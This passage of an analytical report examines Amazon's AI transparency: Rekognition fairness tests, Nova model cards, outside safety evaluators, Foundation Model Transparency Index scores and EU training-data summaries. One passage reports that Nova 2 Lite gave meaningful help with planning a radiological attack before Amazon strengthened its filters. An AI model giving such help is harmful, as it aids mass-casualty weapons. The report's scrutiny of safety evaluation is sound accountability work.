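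The advice is good, since AWS can't test every customer's camera in advance. But if no single dataset is enough, AWS should publish results from several. AWS says it already tests Rekognition on multiple datasets, with labels for gender, age and skin tone, yet the card includes results from only one dataset and none broken down by age. The limits of a single dataset also don't justify withholding the sample size or the results for the other five groups. AWS could publish both with the same warning.

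Many customers couldn't do the testing themselves. At the miss rate in the card, a customer would need about 10,700 genuine pairs to expect three misses. To check six groups, it would need roughly 64,000 pairs, with reliable labels for skin tone and gender. Few companies have such data about their users, and many would rather not collect it. A smaller test would reveal serious problems, such as a camera that makes the system fail one time in 50, but not a moderate difference between groups.

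### The outside evaluators

AWS says in the Nova 2 Lite card that third parties carry out red teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour), but it doesn't name them. Amazon has said more about Nova Premier, according to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*. That report is part of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), a recurring assessment of what AI developers disclose.

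Amazon named ActiveFence and Innodata as red-teaming firms. It used the Gomes Group for chemical risks, Nemesys Insights for nuclear risks and Deloitte for biological risks. It also named METR, an organisation that tests whether AI models have dangerous capabilities. Amazon said it contracts and pays its external evaluators, including METR.

Stanford CRFM gave Amazon the point on indicator 51, which covers who the contracted evaluators are. It withheld the point on indicator 50, which also covers the terms of their work, because Amazon hadn't disclosed those terms. The terms matter more than the payment, since companies pay their financial auditors too. A reader needs to know whether an evaluator could have published a bad result or whether Amazon controlled what was published.

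Krishna, Memelli and colleagues at Amazon gave more detail on the newer model in January 2026, in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*. They evaluated it for three kinds of severe risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They wrote that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release" with its current safeguards.

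METR's own statement, which the paper reprints, makes a narrower claim, that the model doesn't cross Amazon's threshold for automating AI research. METR based this mainly on results Amazon shared, including transcripts of the model's attempts at research tasks. It was more confident because it also received information that helped it judge whether Amazon had seriously underestimated the model. This is a useful second opinion on Amazon's tests, but METR doesn't describe running its own. The paper names no external reviewer for cyberattacks.

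Nemesys Insights ran a study with nearly 800 participants to test whether the model would help people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Krishna and colleagues report that the model stayed below Amazon's overall threshold but gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. Amazon's summary is the only public account of the study, and it doesn't include a figure for how much the model helped. Still, Amazon deserves credit for reporting an unwelcome finding.

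The service card mentions neither the finding nor the fix. In the card, which is dated the month before the paper, AWS says it sees "no indications" that Nova 2 Lite increases access to information about such threats, compared with internet searches, scientific articles and paid experts. That may be true of the service with the stronger filters. AWS used almost the same sentence about Titan in 2024.

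## How outside assessors have scored Amazon's disclosure

Two groups of researchers have scored how much Amazon discloses. One runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which covers everything a company publishes about its main model. The other, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, grades the training data summaries that EU law now requires. Amazon does about as well as its large competitors on the FMTI and better than most of them on the training data summaries, but neither result is good.

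### How the index works

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) since 2023. They score each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use after release.

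Every indicator has a written standard and a sample answer that would pass. The sample answer for training data size lists 3 trillion tokens (chunks of text), plus counts of images and hours of audio. Amazon instead gave the maximum prompt length its Nova models accept, and got no point.

The researchers ask each company for a report and then let it improve its answers. When asked about the stages of its model's release, Amazon first answered "No disclosure". It then added that customers had tested the model in a private beta for four or five weeks before the public launch, and it received the point. Wan and colleagues found that companies that engaged more with the process scored considerably higher, so a low score can partly reflect a careless reply to the questionnaire.

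### Amazon's totals

In the first edition, in October 2023, Amazon was one of three companies that scored well below the average of 37. It did better in May 2024, when the researchers scored Titan Text Express, one of its older text models. The service card earned points for central documentation and for describing the model's capabilities, limitations and risks. But Amazon scored zero on all ten indicators about the data itself, including its size, sources, licences and personal information. In December 2025 the researchers scored Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model.

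| Edition | Amazon | Google | Meta | Average of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 41 | 47 | 60 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 39 | 41 | 31 | 41 |

The average fell sharply, but the two editions are hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them stricter. They also scored four new companies, all of which did badly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been 49.

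For the same reason, Amazon's loss of two points doesn't show that it became more secretive. The changes may have hurt Amazon more than some other companies. In 2024, a company could earn separate points for describing its model's limitations and its risks, which service cards do at length. In 2025, the researchers merged these topics and asked for more specific answers.

The ranking within 2025 is more informative, because every company faced the same questions. Amazon came sixth of 13. Wan and colleagues class it as one of four companies that sell mainly to other businesses. The other three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) took the top three places with an average of 78, twice Amazon's score. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, so selling mainly to businesses evidently doesn't prevent a company from disclosing a lot.

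### Where Nova Premier lost points

Stanford CRFM gave Amazon half of the points for the model and half for its use after release, but only 6 of the 34 for what went into it. For training data, Amazon got 3 points out of 20. One was for listing how it acquires data: licensing, crawling the web, generating data with other models, and having people create or annotate it. The other two were for giving a purpose for the generated data and for naming three processing steps: filtering, removing duplicates and adding metadata.

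Amazon nearly met the standard on some of the 17 items for which it scored zero. It named the *New York Times* as a source of licensed data, but didn't say whether it had other licensors. It listed the 15 languages it emphasised, but the standard requires the share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the text. Amazon fell far short on most of the other items, including the name of its web crawler and how a website can opt out.

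Amazon's promise not to train on customers' prompts applies to Bedrock. On its public Nova website, nova.amazon.com, Amazon keeps conversations and may use them to develop its services, "including artificial intelligence models". The assessors withheld the point for Amazon's answer about users' data because it didn't say clearly whether this use meant training, or whether Amazon also used data from other products.

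Amazon also got no point for evaluating risks. It had listed five kinds: safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, and severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. The standard requires figures for most of the risks a company lists, and Amazon had published them only for safety and severe risks, one short of the three it needed. AWS included a fairness figure in its later card for Nova 2 Lite, so it might get this point today.

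Amazon scored zero on all four indicators for basic information about its model, such as size and architecture. Google and OpenAI also scored zero on these. Some other points were very easy to get. For example, Amazon earned one for disclosing that it trained the model on AWS computers.

### What the index can't measure

The score of 39 is for Amazon's whole disclosure, and the service card contributed little to it. Amazon mentions its cards in four of its 100 answers and got the point for two of them, one for the list of risks and the other for documentation on responsible use. For the second, the assessors wrote that AWS's general Responsible AI Policy was sufficient, so the long deployment advice, probably the best part of the cards, made no difference to the score.

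The index also mostly gives points for disclosure, whatever the company discloses. Amazon got one point for saying that it doesn't coordinate evaluations with any government or AI safety institute, the same as it would have got for naming a government institute it worked with. It got another for explaining how outsiders can report flaws in its models, although its terms forbid them to share their findings with any third party. A customer might find both the lack of coordination and the ban on sharing findings worrying, but the total score doesn't show either.

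A few indicators depend on what a company does, not just what it reports, so a company can't score 100 just by being honest about how closed it is. Amazon said that it doesn't release Nova Premier's weights or let third parties see the training data, and it scored zero on both indicators.

### The EU's compulsory summary

Unlike the FMTI, the EU's AI Act is legally binding. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Under the European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, a provider must identify itself and the model, and describe the public datasets, private datasets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data it used and how it processed them.

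The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027, and these include Nova Premier, released in April 2025. Nova 2 Lite came out in December 2025, so Amazon needed a summary for it at release.

By March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summary that followed the template, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers were delaying, each waiting for another to publish the first fully compliant summary.

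Amazon's original card for Nova 2 Lite had no such summary either. Amazon has since added one, last updated on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. The original card described the training data in a single clause, and the card now describes it largely under the template's headings.

The service card is a sensible place for Amazon's public summary. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives Amazon full marks for the document's accessibility. It complains that some summaries turned up almost by accident, and that OpenAI put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

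### How the Lab graded Amazon's summary

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab check up to 242 details in each summary. The Lab's *Methodology* weights each detail from 1 to 25 by how important they think it is. Identifying the exact model, for example, counts five times as much as giving the date of its EU launch. They add up the weighted results and divide by the maximum to get percentage scores for transparency and usefulness. Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness combines accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to show whether people such as copyright holders could act on the information.

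On 4 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab gave Amazon's summary 71.93% for transparency and 62.3% for usefulness. Both scores are a C+, which starts at 60% and means "somewhat transparent and useful with major limitations".

| Part of the summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 88% | 84% |
| General information | 82% | 100% |
| Public datasets | 51% | 44% |
| Private datasets | 78% | 100% |
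| Scraped web data | 77% | 40% |
| User data | 45% | 50% |
| Synthetic and other data | 78% | 59% |
| Data processing | 80% | 79% |

Amazon scored highest on the parts that reveal least about the data. Its lowest transparency score was for user data, a subject on which it had given the FMTI an unclear answer. Its lowest usefulness score was for scraped data, the part a website owner would probably read first. The main omission was a list of the large public datasets Amazon used. The Lab also found many of the descriptions too general.

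The percentages are probably generous. The researchers can't inspect the training data, so they assume that a summary is correct unless it contradicts itself. A company can also score well while disclosing very little, as long as what it discloses is clear. For data processing, Amazon's summary scored 17% for completeness but 100% for clarity, consistency and correctness, which brought its transparency score to 80%. Different weights would produce different totals, so a gap of a few points between two companies doesn't mean much.

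### Amazon against the others

Amazon's grades were above average. The Lab had graded 38 summaries when enforcement began. Most averaged about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had graded 64 models by December 2026. It ranks Amazon's Nova 2 Lite 19th, ahead of every graded model from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4 got a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. Meta's Muse Spark and two other Muse models got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

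The best grades went mostly to smaller developers and public projects. Pleias got an A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, and the Swiss AI Initiative got an A and an A+ for its Apertus model. But at least one large company, NVIDIA, did better than Amazon on transparency, with a B for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models.

Amazon's good position depends on a single summary. The Lab still lists Nova 2 Sonic, the speech model, among 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it could not find one. By August, AWS was advertising a successor, Nova 2.5 Sonic, which is on neither the Lab's list of published summaries nor its list of missing ones.

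The missing list includes 14 Google models. The Lab calls the list preliminary, and Google may disagree with some entries because it tends to publish one summary for a whole family of models. The Lab objects to this practice because readers can't tell which data went into which model.

IBM is also on the list, with four models, despite its record score on the FMTI. A company can evidently do very well on a voluntary questionnaire and still leave gaps in what the law requires.

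### Trade secrets and an unclear template

Developers who disclose little about their data usually cite trade secrets. The AI Act partly allows for this. Recital 107, which explains the purpose of the summary, says it should take trade secrets into account and be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. But the recital also gives a list of the main datasets as an example of what a provider could include, and Amazon's summary has no such list.

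Keeping some details secret is reasonable. A competitor could learn a lot from the exact mix of data or the filtering methods, but much less from the names of public datasets, which it can usually download itself. The name of a web crawler is hardly a secret, since a well-behaved crawler sends its name to every site it visits.

The FMTI makes some allowance for confidentiality. Amazon could have earned the point on payments for licensed data by saying that its contracts barred it from disclosing them. Instead, Amazon said only that it "does not disclose this information publicly", and it gave the index no reasons for its other refusals.

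Fear of lawsuits may explain this better than fear of competitors. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a list of datasets could help the next plaintiff. The Lab found that none of the summaries it had read by August mentioned any data source at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. A company's lawyers might well advise it to stay vague, but copyright holders are among the people the summary is supposed to help.

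Developers have a better case when they complain about the template, which asks for the top 10% of the domains that a provider crawled. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether this meant the top 10% for each type of content or for all of it together, and how to measure the amount of content from each domain. Two honest companies with the same data could therefore publish quite different lists. But this can't explain why, as of August, the Lab hadn't found any provider that named the specific websites it crawled, because a provider could choose one reading, state it and publish the list.

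The template doesn't require vague wording either. The Lab criticises Microsoft for saying that it "may" take certain steps to filter illegal content, because readers can't tell whether it did. AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, a general statement about its AI services, similarly says that AWS "may train and test on" licensed, proprietary, synthetic, open-source and publicly available data, which would be true of almost any developer.

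The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered copyright, safety and cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, didn't say which companies had to answer, so it is unclear whether Amazon was one of them.
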